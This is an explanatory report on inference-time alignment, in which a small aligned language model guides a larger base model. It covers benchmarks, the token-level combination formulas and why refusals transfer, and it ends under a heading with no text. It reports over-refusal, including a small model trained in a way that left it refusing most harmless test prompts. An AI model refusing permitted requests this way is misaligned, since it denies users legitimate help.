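# Helpfulness and harmlessness when a small aligned model guides a larger unaligned model during text generation

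## The two objectives, the two models and what counts as a loss

Inference-time alignment changes how a language model behaves while it generates text, without changing the model itself. In one form, a small model that already follows instructions and declines harmful requests steers a much larger model that has not learned to do either. The pair often refuses harmful requests about as reliably as the small model does. Results on ordinary requests are more mixed. The pair often does better than the small model but worse than the large model would have done with its own alignment training. The same result can therefore count as a gain or a loss depending on which model the pair is compared with, and published studies use different comparisons.

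A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each choice becomes part of the input for the next, so a small correction early in a response can change everything after it.

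### Base models, aligned models and the case for combining them

Developers usually train an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, using a very large and varied body of writing. They then train it further, on a much smaller scale, using curated examples or people's judgements of which of two responses is better. This produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses "alignment" more narrowly, to mean mainly the ability to follow instructions.

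Mixing two models rests on the hypothesis that knowledge and skill come from pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly filters them. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, illustrate this with a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. A small aligned model replies with a place but gets the city wrong. A large base model has the right city but may not treat the question as a request for a place. Ideally, a combination would get the form of the answer from the small model and the city from the large one.

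Aligning the large model directly would achieve the same thing, but it takes a lot of compute, which is one practical reason people look for alternatives. Fei and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat the alignment stage for every model size in every family, and that a single part of it took 11,776 hours of H100 processor time for Tulu 3, a model with 405 billion parameters. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), which proposes its own way of combining models, notes that small models take less compute to align but that their limited capacity restricts their use.

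Even a large budget doesn't help when a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) designed proxy-tuning, described in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, for this case as well. It needs the large model's output scores but not its weights. Those scores can also be hard to get. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

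A small aligned model can also be reused to guide models from other families. Fei and colleagues used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters) to guide Google's Gemma-2-27b. On various tasks, the pair outperformed Llama-2-70b-chat, which is ten times the size of the guiding model.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user legitimately asked, including whether it is correct. Harmlessness is how far a response avoids causing or assisting harm. Both terms go back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which aimed for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) ranks this framework among the most influential. In the 2021 paper, a helpful model clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can, asks for details it lacks and redirects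 ill-informed requests. A harmless model is not offensive or discriminatory and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts. The paper lists accuracy under honesty, but this report includes it in helpfulness because a wrong answer does not help the user.

They also concede that what people consider harmful varies with culture and context, and that the best behaviour will involve some compromise between the criteria. Three requests show where that compromise is needed.

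Mitchell and colleagues give "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?" as an example of a request on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because whatever serves the user's purpose does harm. The conflict depends partly on how helpfulness is defined. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) judges helpfulness without regard to harm, so accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful. If only legitimate requests count, refusing to help the thief does not make a model less helpful. Results obtained under the two definitions are not interchangeable, because a model that learns to refuse such requests loses helpfulness only under the first.

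The question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace raises no conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Almost any reply is harmless, so the quality of a reply depends only on competence.

A request for help killing a Python process is harmless, but it shares its verb with a request for help killing a person. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) use this pair in *XSTest* to illustrate "exaggerated safety", more often called over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. Helping the programmer satisfies both aims, but the model has to tell the two requests apart. A model that cannot do so reliably must risk either helping with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, and the more it leans towards refusal, the more programmers it turns away. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human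 Feedback* that the two objectives also conflicted during training.

### How researchers measure them

Four collections of prompts serve as tests of harm:

- ToxiGen is a set of 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, generated with GPT-3; in the version Liu and colleagues ran, the model receives a list of hateful sentences and a classifier decides whether its continuation is toxic.
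- HEx-PHI grew out of the 330 harmful instructions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote to cover 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, with GPT-4 rating each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.
- BeaverTails contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, built from deliberately provocative questions, which annotators checked against 14 categories of harm.
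- The harmlessness split of HH-RLHF, the dataset of Bai and colleagues, consists of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model and marked the more harmful of two replies.

Tests of help are more varied:

- The helpfulness split of HH-RLHF has crowdworkers asking for assistance with any text-based task and marking the better of two replies.
- AlpacaEval has a strong language model compare responses to open-ended instructions with those of a reference model, and reports how often the tested model wins.
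- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and the score is the share of correct final answers.

XSTest, the test of over-refusal, pairs 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones with 200 prompts that really are unsafe.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *DataShield* (2026) reports HEx-PHI results as the share of attacks that succeed, whereas Qi and colleagues reported an average rating and the share of responses rated 5. AlpacaEval rewarded long answers until a later version corrected for length, which, according to *RainbowPO* (2024), raised its rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. A large model in *SafeSpec* (2026) solved 98% of GSM8K problems and the small model beside it solved 86%, whereas Llama-2-70b-chat,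 the strongest model in much of the early work on guided generation, solved about half. The early scores are still useful for comparing methods on the same models, but not for judging what current models can do.

A more serious weakness is that a model can score well on the harm tests without being helpful. Bai and colleagues suspected that a reply such as "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good score on their provocative prompts. They would have preferred a model that explains what is wrong with the request and tries to talk the user out of it, but a scale whose best rating is "harmless" gives no extra credit for doing so. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model that refused every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless.

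The ToxiGen classifier measures only toxicity, so a model that repeats one innocuous word until it runs out of space scores as well as one that objects to the hateful sentences. This is a realistic worry with base models, which, as Liu and colleagues observe, tend to repeat themselves endlessly when nothing prevents it. The sample response they print from a guided model is a fluent refusal, but the toxicity score alone would not show that. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so a low refusal rate there is not evidence of competence. A claim about the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore needs at least one test of each, run on the same combination of models.

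### Three comparison points

Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat to guide the base version of Llama-2-70B, and the pair solved 32.0% of the GSM8K problems. The table compares that figure with the models' scores on their own. The instructions column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the response being tested over one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Open-ended instructions, win rate (%) | GSM8K, correct (%) | ToxiGen, toxic (%) |
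|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone (70B) | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 |
| Small aligned model alone (7B) | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Combination | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Large model aligned directly (70B) | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 |

The combination does far better than the large base model alone on every test. But the base model is easy to beat, because it often fails to address the question, and its score then reflects poor instruction-following more than a lack of knowledge. In Fei and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama-2-70b scored 78.3% on a set of science questions, slightly more than its aligned counterpart, but 10.0% on GSM8K.

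The small aligned model alone is a harder baseline to beat. It also matters in practice, because there is no reason to run the large model if the combination does no better than the small one. The combination scores nine percentage points higher than the small model in mathematics, but it cannot improve on ToxiGen, where the small model already produced no toxic text.

Comparing the guided model with a large model aligned directly shows what a user loses by guiding instead of training. The user loses nothing on ToxiGen, very little on open-ended instructions, and almost twenty points in mathematics. When researchers write that guidance has "degraded" a model's helpfulness, normally only this comparison supports the claim. The guided model's 32.0% in mathematics is a clear gain by either of the other two comparisons.

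Liu and colleagues condense the comparison into a single figure, the gap closed:

$$
\text{gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{combination}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{base}}}
$$

The three *S* terms are the scores of the combination, the large base model alone and the large model aligned directly, all on the same test. The formula gives 0 if guidance did not improve on the base model and 1 if it did as well as direct alignment. It also works where lower scores are better, since the signs cancel. For the scores in the table, it gives 97% on open-ended instructions, 53% on GSM8K and 100% on ToxiGen.

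The paper's main result is that the combination closes an average of 88% of the gap for the 70B model over five scores. Two of these scores come from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. On one of them the combination beat the directly aligned model and so closed more than 100% of the gap, which helps offset the weak mathematics result in the average. The average also doesn't show how well the small model does alone. By the same formula, the 7B chat model closes about 76% of the gap by itself, so most of the 88% was available without running the large model.

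Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by setting 0 at the small aligned model's score and keeping 1 at the large aligned model's. Their combinations achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy on that scale, which is harder than closing 70% of the gap as Liu and colleagues measure it. Liu and colleagues' GSM8K result falls from 53% to 31% when converted to this scale. Their ToxiGen result can't be converted, because the small and large aligned models both score zero on ToxiGen, so there is no gap between them.

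Combining the two models often works better than using either alone but not as well as aligning the large model directly. With Gemma-2, Fei and colleagues report averages over eleven benchmarks of 12.4 for the large base model, 55.7 for the small aligned model, 70.3 for the combination and 74.4 for the large aligned model. With Llama-2, the combination scored slightly higher than the large aligned model, 57.9 against 56.7, so direct alignment is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

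The directly aligned model can even be a poor reference point. The aligned version of OLMo-7b, an openly released model, scored 14.1% on GSM8K, while its base version scored 18.8%. The combination scored 24.2%, better than either, but the formula gives a negative number because the aligned model scored below the base model. In other cases the directly aligned model does not exist, which is most likely when guidance is most attractive. Mitchell and colleagues had this problem with the first Llama family, whose largest base model had 65 billion parameters. The largest aligned version available to them, Vicuna, had 33 billion, so they had to use it as the upper reference.

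## How the models' predictions are combined at each token

Mitchell et al. and Liu et al. combined their models with the same rule. At each token, the rule takes the change that alignment made to the small model's predictions and applies it to the large base model's predictions. Liu et al. took the rule from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling the toxicity or sentiment of generated text. Mitchell et al. derived it from the mathematics of fine-tuning, and their derivation shows where the rule is exact and where it rests on an assumption.

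### Deriving the rule from fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest reward without moving too far from the base model. The reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), is a number for how good the response *y* is as a reply to the prompt *x*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and it acts as a penalty. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model π maximises

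$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)
$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole response *y* given the prompt *x*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a large β, the model stays close to the base model even when that lowers the reward.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$
\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)
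$$

Fine-tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This solution, π\*, is the best one because the objective can be rearranged as β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

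Developers normally start with a reward and train a model to earn it. Mitchell and colleagues start with two finished models, a base model and its fine-tuned version, and work out a reward for which the fine-tuned version would be the exact solution:

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}
$$

This is the implicit reward. It is high for responses that fine-tuning made more likely and low for those it made less likely. Substituting it into the solution gives π<sub>tuned</sub> again, with *Z*(*x*) equal to one. The identity holds however the developers trained the model. Vicuna, for example, learned from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, with no reward involved, and Mitchell and colleagues could still compute an implicit reward for it. A high implicit reward therefore means only that fine-tuning made a response more likely, and is not evidence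 that the response is good.

Since β cancels out, they set it to one. For the small models, the identity then reads: the aligned model's probability equals the base model's probability times the ratio between the two. The last step keeps the ratio and replaces the small base model with a large one:

$$
\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large base}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small base}}(y \mid x)}
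$$

Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning because the result is meant to imitate a fine-tuned large model. The steps before the replacement are algebra, but the replacement assumes that alignment would have changed the large model in roughly the way it changed the small one.

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the small models' ratio would at least rank responses in the right order. The small base model's probabilities would have to equal the large base model's raised to some positive power and rescaled, and the same would have to hold, with the same power, for the two aligned models. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes which response is most likely, so the conditions fail on any question where the right answer is most likely under the large base model but a wrong answer is most likely under the small one. Such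 questions are a main reason for using a large model. The paper adds an error term for departures from these conditions, but the ranking is reliable only while that error stays small.

### The same rule written with logits

Liu and colleagues' method, proxy-tuning, works with logits. With the adjustable strength that they test as an option, the formula for the next token is

$$
p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left[s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\left(s_{\text{small tuned}} - s_{\text{small base}}\right)\right]
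$$

Each *s* is one model's list of logits. The small aligned model is the guide, and α is the guidance strength. Liu and colleagues omit α in their main experiments, which is the same as setting it to one.

This is emulated fine-tuning again. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token at a given step. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax result unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the formula uses logits or log-probabilities. The bracket is then the guide's log-probabilities minus those of the same small model before alignment, or the tuning difference for short. Undoing the logarithms turns the sum into a product:

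$$
p(\text{next token}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}}{p_{\text{small base}}}\right)^{\alpha}
$$

At α = 1 this is Mitchell and colleagues' rule, applied to one token instead of a whole response.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies the simpler case of combining an aligned model with the model it was trained from, which is the same size. It proves that multiplying the implicit reward by a strength α gives the model that training would have produced with a KL penalty of β/α instead of β. Setting α to 2 therefore imitates a model aligned under half the penalty, and setting it to 0 removes the alignment. A weaker penalty lets a model drift further from fluent text, and at a strength of 10 the paper's sample output began to lose coherence.

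The terms of the formula can be grouped in two ways when α = 1:

$$
s_{\text{large}} + \left(s_{\text{small tuned}} - s_{\text{small base}}\right) \;=\; s_{\text{small tuned}} + \left(s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{small base}}\right)
$$

On the left, the large model generates the text and the small pair corrects its behaviour. On the right, the small aligned model generates the text, and the bracket adds what a model gains from being larger. Liu and colleagues point out this second reading, as do Mitchell and colleagues. The two groupings give the same output unless a bracket is scaled. Multiplying the left-hand bracket by α strengthens the effect of alignment. Mitchell and colleagues also tried multiplying the right-hand bracket by up to 1.5, which strengthens the effect of size.

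Both brackets are differences between log probabilities, which can be unreliable for rare tokens. If the small base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the large model gives it one in ten thousand, the rule multiplies the guide's probability for that token by 100, although neither model estimates such small probabilities well. Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the size correction only to the guide's most probable tokens. This reduced factual errors slightly when those tokens covered 95% of the guide's probability, but errors rose when they covered 90% or 80%, so the problem does not seem to have been severe in their tests.

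The tuning difference can also include effects that don't come from training. Liu and colleagues prompted the guide in the chat format it had learned, but gave both base models plain text. On TruthfulQA, they also gave the guide alone a written instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. Part of what they transferred to the large model on that test was therefore the effect of this instruction, which anyone could change without retraining a model.

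### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and gives each prompt only two possible next tokens. For the harmful request, one token begins a compliant answer and the other begins a refusal. For the factual question, one token is correct and the other is wrong.

| Model | Harmful request, comply / refuse | Factual question, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large base | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
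| Small base | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Small aligned (guide) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.85 |

With two options, the calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. The large base model's odds of refusing are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Alignment raised the small model's odds of refusing from 0.03/0.97 to 0.97/0.03, a factor of about 1,045. At α = 1, the combined odds are 0.0204 × 1,045, or about 21.3, so the probability of refusal is 21.3/22.3, or 96%.

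On the factual question, the large base model's odds of being right are 3. Alignment multiplied the small model's odds by about 0.265, lowering them from 0.667 to 0.176. Multiplying the large model's odds by the same factor gives combined odds of about 0.79, or a 44% probability of a right answer. For other strengths, the factor is raised to the power α.

| Guidance strength | Refuses the harmful request | Answers the factual question correctly |
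|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 40% | 61% |
| α = 1 | 96% | 44% |
| α = 2 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The large model still has its knowledge, since its own logits are the same in every row. The small model got worse at this question during alignment, and the rule applied that decline to the large model's predictions along with the refusal. The rule transfers both the good and bad effects of the small model's alignment.

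The combined probabilities can also fall outside the range between the two models' probabilities. At α = 2, the combination refuses more often than the guide, which refuses 97% of the time. At α = 3, it would answer the factual question correctly 5% of the time, compared with 15% for the guide.

If we instead increase the effect of size by multiplying the difference between the two base models by 1.5, and leave the tuning difference unchanged, the refusal rate is 95% and the answer is right 63% of the time. The refusal rate barely changes because the two base models behave almost identically on the harmful request. The extra weight affects the factual question, where they differ a great deal. Real prompts may not divide so neatly, but the example shows that a single α is not the only possible setting.

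Suppose that alignment had not changed the small model's knowledge, so that the guide also gave the right answer a probability of 0.40. The two small models would then agree, the tuning difference would be zero, and the combination would keep the large model's 75% at any strength. The guide would still be wrong more often than right, but this would not lower the combination's accuracy, because the subtraction removes whatever the two small models have in common.

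### Averaging the probabilities instead

A simpler way to combine two models is to average their probabilities:

$$
p(\text{next token}) = w\,p_{\text{large}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{small tuned}}
$$

Averaging the two models' predictions needs no small base model, but without one, the formula cannot separate the effects of alignment from gaps in the guide's knowledge. In the case where alignment left the small model's knowledge unchanged, equal weights give a right answer (0.75 + 0.40)/2 = 57.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the tuning difference. On the harmful request, equal weights give a refusal rate of only 49.5%, because half of the result still comes from a model that almost always complies. More weight on the guide would raise the refusal rate but also bring in more of the guide's wrong answers.

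Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that sampling responses from a weighted average of several models gives an expected share of right answers equal to the same weighted average of the models' own scores, so it can never exceed the best model's score. The proof covers averages of the probabilities of whole responses. Methods that average token by token only approximate this, and in their experiments with pairs of different models, these methods scored below the mean of the two models.

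Multiplying probabilities is not subject to this limit. A response that either model gives a very low probability remains unlikely in the product, so the result concentrates on responses that are plausible under both models. Chan and colleagues found that products consistently outperformed averages. Their models were instruction-tuned and fairly close in size, between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and they did not divide by a third model, so the result supports multiplication in general more than it supports emulated fine-tuning. In an ordinary product, the large base model's 2% probability of refusing would keep the refusal rate low. Emulated fine-tuning offsets this by dividing the small aligned model's probability of refusing by the small base model's. The small base model was just as unlikely to refuse as the large one, so this ratio is very large.

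### Single tokens and whole responses

The derivation applies to whole responses, but models write one token at a time. Using the formula exactly would require *Z*(*x*), a sum over every response the model could write, which is infeasible to compute. Mitchell and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities at each token, where the sum runs only over the vocabulary.

The two procedures do not give the same probabilities. Write *w*<sub>t</sub> for the product of the three models' terms at step *t*, before rescaling. Then

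$$
P_{\text{exact}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\prod_t w_t}{Z(x)}, \qquad
P_{\text{per token}}(y \mid x) = \prod_t \frac{w_t}{Z(x, y_{<t})}
$$

where *y*<sub><t</sub> is the text written before step *t*. The exact version divides every response by the same number, so their relative probabilities stay as they were. The per-token version divides by a number that depends on the text so far, and different responses therefore have different divisors. There is no error if the large model is the same as the small base model and α = 1, since every divisor is then one and the formula just reproduces the guide. With a different large model or a different strength, there generally is.

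Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with GPT-2, an early and fairly weak model. They multiplied its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" by its predictions after "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who were also authors. Multiplying token by token put too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is likely after both openings, so it gets a high combined probability at the first step, even though the full sentences that begin with it are not especially likely. The researchers then compared the combined probabilities of 200 completions with the probabilities GPT-2 gave them after an opening that asked directly for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions, but only 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they multiplied token by token.

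This is a toy experiment, and it combines two prompts instead of applying a tuning difference. The error should be smaller in guided generation, because an aligned model's prediction for the next token already reflects where the response is likely to go. Using the same account of fine-tuning as a trade-off between reward and penalty, Ding and colleagues show formally that the tuning difference summed over an unfinished response measures how much that beginning has raised the reward the model can expect by the end. But this expected reward assumes that the small model continues the response, and the large model may continue it differently. The approximation seems to work well when the models are the same size. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that changing the strength token by token gave behaviour very similar to that of models retrained with the corresponding penalty.

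Chan and colleagues reduce the error by generating several responses in parallel, usually ten in their experiments. They use sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that gives each unfinished response a weight to correct for the per-token rescaling. When the weights become too uneven, the method drops responses with low weights and copies those with high weights. As the number of responses grows, the results approach the exact distribution.

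Another method leaves the large model's predictions unchanged and uses the small pair to choose between longer pieces of text. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample several short continuations from the large model, score each by the tuning difference summed over the whole response so far, and keep the best. Typically, they keep four unfinished responses and sample four five-token continuations of each, which gives sixteen candidates to score per round.

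W2S-AlignTree builds on this idea with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the tree is an unfinished response, and the search repeats four steps:

1. It follows the tree from the prompt to an unfinished response that looks worth extending. The choice depends on the score so far, the large model's own probabilities and how often the search has been there before, with a bonus where the large model is uncertain.
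2. The large model extends that response with several new pieces of text, each starting with a different token from among its most probable ones.
3. The small pair scores each extended response by the tuning difference.
4. The search passes the best score back up the tree, so that each earlier point carries the highest score found beyond it.

When the search ends, the method collects finished responses from the most promising branches, scores each one as a whole and returns the one with the highest score. Most game-playing programs pass back an average score instead, because an opponent may block the best line of play. Text generation has no opponent, so one good response is enough.

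The benefit of searching seems to depend on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that emulated fine-tuning with a well-chosen strength was slightly better at making film reviews positive, but their search was clearly better at summarising. They suggest that making a review positive takes only small changes of wording, such as replacing "hate" with "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since single-token steps worked best for film reviews and slightly longer steps worked best for summaries.

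Searching has a drawback for refusals, because the small pair can only choose from what the large model writes. In the worked example, the large base model refuses 2% of the time. If it wrote sixteen openings independently, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one was a refusal, and otherwise the small pair would have none to choose. Changing the logits gives a 96% refusal rate for the same models. W2S-AlignTree tries different first tokens, which should help if a refusal begins with one of them. The two teams' main tasks were sentiment, summarising and following instructions, none of which measures refusals directly. In contrast to searching, Liu and colleagues showed that proxy-tuning can produce text that a base model would hardly ever write. When the guide was trained to put four hash signs before its final answer in mathematics, the combination did the same in more than 99.7%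 of its responses.

### What the method needs and what it costs

The three models can come from different families, but they must share a vocabulary so that the logits being added at each position in the list belong to the same token. Searching avoids this requirement, because the large model's output can be converted back into words and then into the small models' tokens before scoring. Converting at every token causes problems, since one model's token may end in the middle of another's. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that stops at "Hello wor". OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 as the next token, because "world" is normally a single token and the model never saw it split at that point in training.

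Models with different vocabularies can be combined by making each one predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds all the valid token sequences that match the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next and adds up their probabilities. The proxy-tuning formula then works as before, because the models share a vocabulary of bytes. Generating text this way is slower because most tokens are several bytes long.

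The method needs the large model's logits and a way to have the model continue a partial response. The interface to GPT-3.5 began a new reply with each request, so Liu and colleagues could only test multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Zhou and colleagues' search does not need the large model's logits. They used it with another version of GPT-3.5, generating 100 tokens at a time to reduce the cost of sending the text back and forth.

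Generating each token requires three forward passes (complete runs of a model on the text so far), one through the large model and two through small ones. Liu and colleagues compared the speed of this method with that of a directly aligned model the same size as the large one. With a pair of 7B small models, generation took about 2.4 times as long when the large model was 13B and 1.5 times as long when it was 70B. The relative slowdown shrinks as the large model grows, because the small pair accounts for a smaller share of the computation. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. A trial version that ran them simultaneously was about as fast as the directly aligned model, but it used three processors instead of one.

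Search can require considerably more computation. Ding and colleagues count one large-model pass per round of the search, plus one small-model pass for each new piece of text. Their count treats writing the new pieces as a single pass, which is accurate only if each piece is one token long, because each token takes a separate pass to generate.

Speculative decoding speeds up combining models token by token. A small model generates several tokens ahead, and a large model checks them in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. Emulated fine-tuning suits this technique because it already includes a small model that generates similar text. Mitchell and colleagues had the guide generate a block of tokens, then ran both base models on the block to find which tokens the full combination would have produced. They kept the tokens before any mismatch and continued from there.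 The final text is the same as if the models had been combined one token at a time.

When Llama-2-7b-chat guided the 70B base model, using blocks of eight tokens raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15, depending on the prompts. Blocks of sixteen were slower because more of the guide's proposed tokens were discarded. The 70B chat model alone produced 9.3 tokens per second, but it ran without speculative decoding, so the comparison favors the combination. The gain depends on how often the guide and the combination choose the same token, and Mitchell and colleagues found that they differed substantially at only a few tokens. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) extends the technique to other ways of combining two models and proves that the tokens still follow the combined probabilities. For weighted averages, it also guarantees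 that a suitable setting is never slower than running both models in full at every token.

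## Why refusals carry over from a small model

To decline a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and begin its response with words such as "I cannot". A small model can do both. After such an opening, even a base model tends to continue with a refusal, so the small model only has to change the large model's choice of token at a few positions. A correct answer to a hard question, by contrast, can depend on many tokens throughout the response, and the small model may not predict the right ones.

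Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing aligned models with their own base versions. Applying it to a small model guiding a larger one requires a further inference, but the mathematics of the tuning difference makes that a fairly small step.

### Recognising the request

Safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe, give a rough idea of how large a model has to be to recognise a harmful request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) compares several of them on seven sets of prompts using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. In the Qwen3Guard family, the 0.6 billion parameter version averaged 84.7 and the 8 billion parameter version averaged 86.2. HaloGuard's own 0.8B classifier scored 90.9, so training seems to matter more than size. Its 4B version improved mainly by missing fewer harmful prompts.

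A guide has to do more than a classifier, and it can learn how to refuse without learning which requests to refuse. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a test of a training method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them first. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B also refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A larger model guided by a model like this would probably refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

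The large base model may also be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces refusals in chat models to one pattern in their internal activations, which appears for harmful prompts and not for harmless ones. The corresponding base models show the same pattern for the same prompts, so alignment seems to connect refusing to a distinction the model already makes. In a guided pair, the small model supplies that connection from outside the large model by changing the words in the output.

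### What the opening decides

Aligned models of the Llama 2 generation refused in very uniform language. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

They then had the base models continue from openings like these. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

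| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Starting a base model's response with a few words of refusal removed most of the harm without any training. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a pattern base models learn from ordinary text, where people who begin by refusing rarely go on to comply. As with ToxiGen, a base model that gave an irrelevant response would also score well.

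A more recent base model behaves similarly. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, report that opening with "I'm sorry" led the base version of Olmo-3-7B to refuse both harmless and harmful requests, while "Okay," led to fewer refusals and more harmful responses. A third opening, a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", made the model more selective about what it refused. Apparently the base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the right opening can make use of that distinction.

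How a response begins also affects how well a model solves problems. In the same study, fixing the first two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. Refusals and correct answers can therefore both depend on the opening, but a refusal requires the model to get much less right afterwards. Almost any continuation of "I'm sorry, but I cannot" is still a refusal, while a model that has started to reason still has to work out every step. A small guide could help a large model start reasoning, but the answer would still depend on what the two models can do together over the rest of the response.

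*Well Begun is Half Done* describes an experiment with longer openings. The researchers took more than 700 prompts, each with a well-aligned response, and kept the first 100 tokens of each response. For every prompt, base models wrote nine more openings of the same length. The researchers ranked the ten openings by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, and by the reward-model score of the full responses that followed. The aligned openings ranked only in the middle for perplexity under the base models, although they were important for steering these models towards preferred responses.

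The researchers also measured the perplexity of the next 50 tokens at each point in the aligned responses. It fell as the base model saw more of the response, fastest at the beginning. This is good evidence that the base model's main difficulty is starting an aligned response, but the same effect occurs in harmful text. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of response. A base model will continue whichever kind of response has begun, so the guide has to act before a harmful answer gets under way.

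### Why alignment changes the opening most

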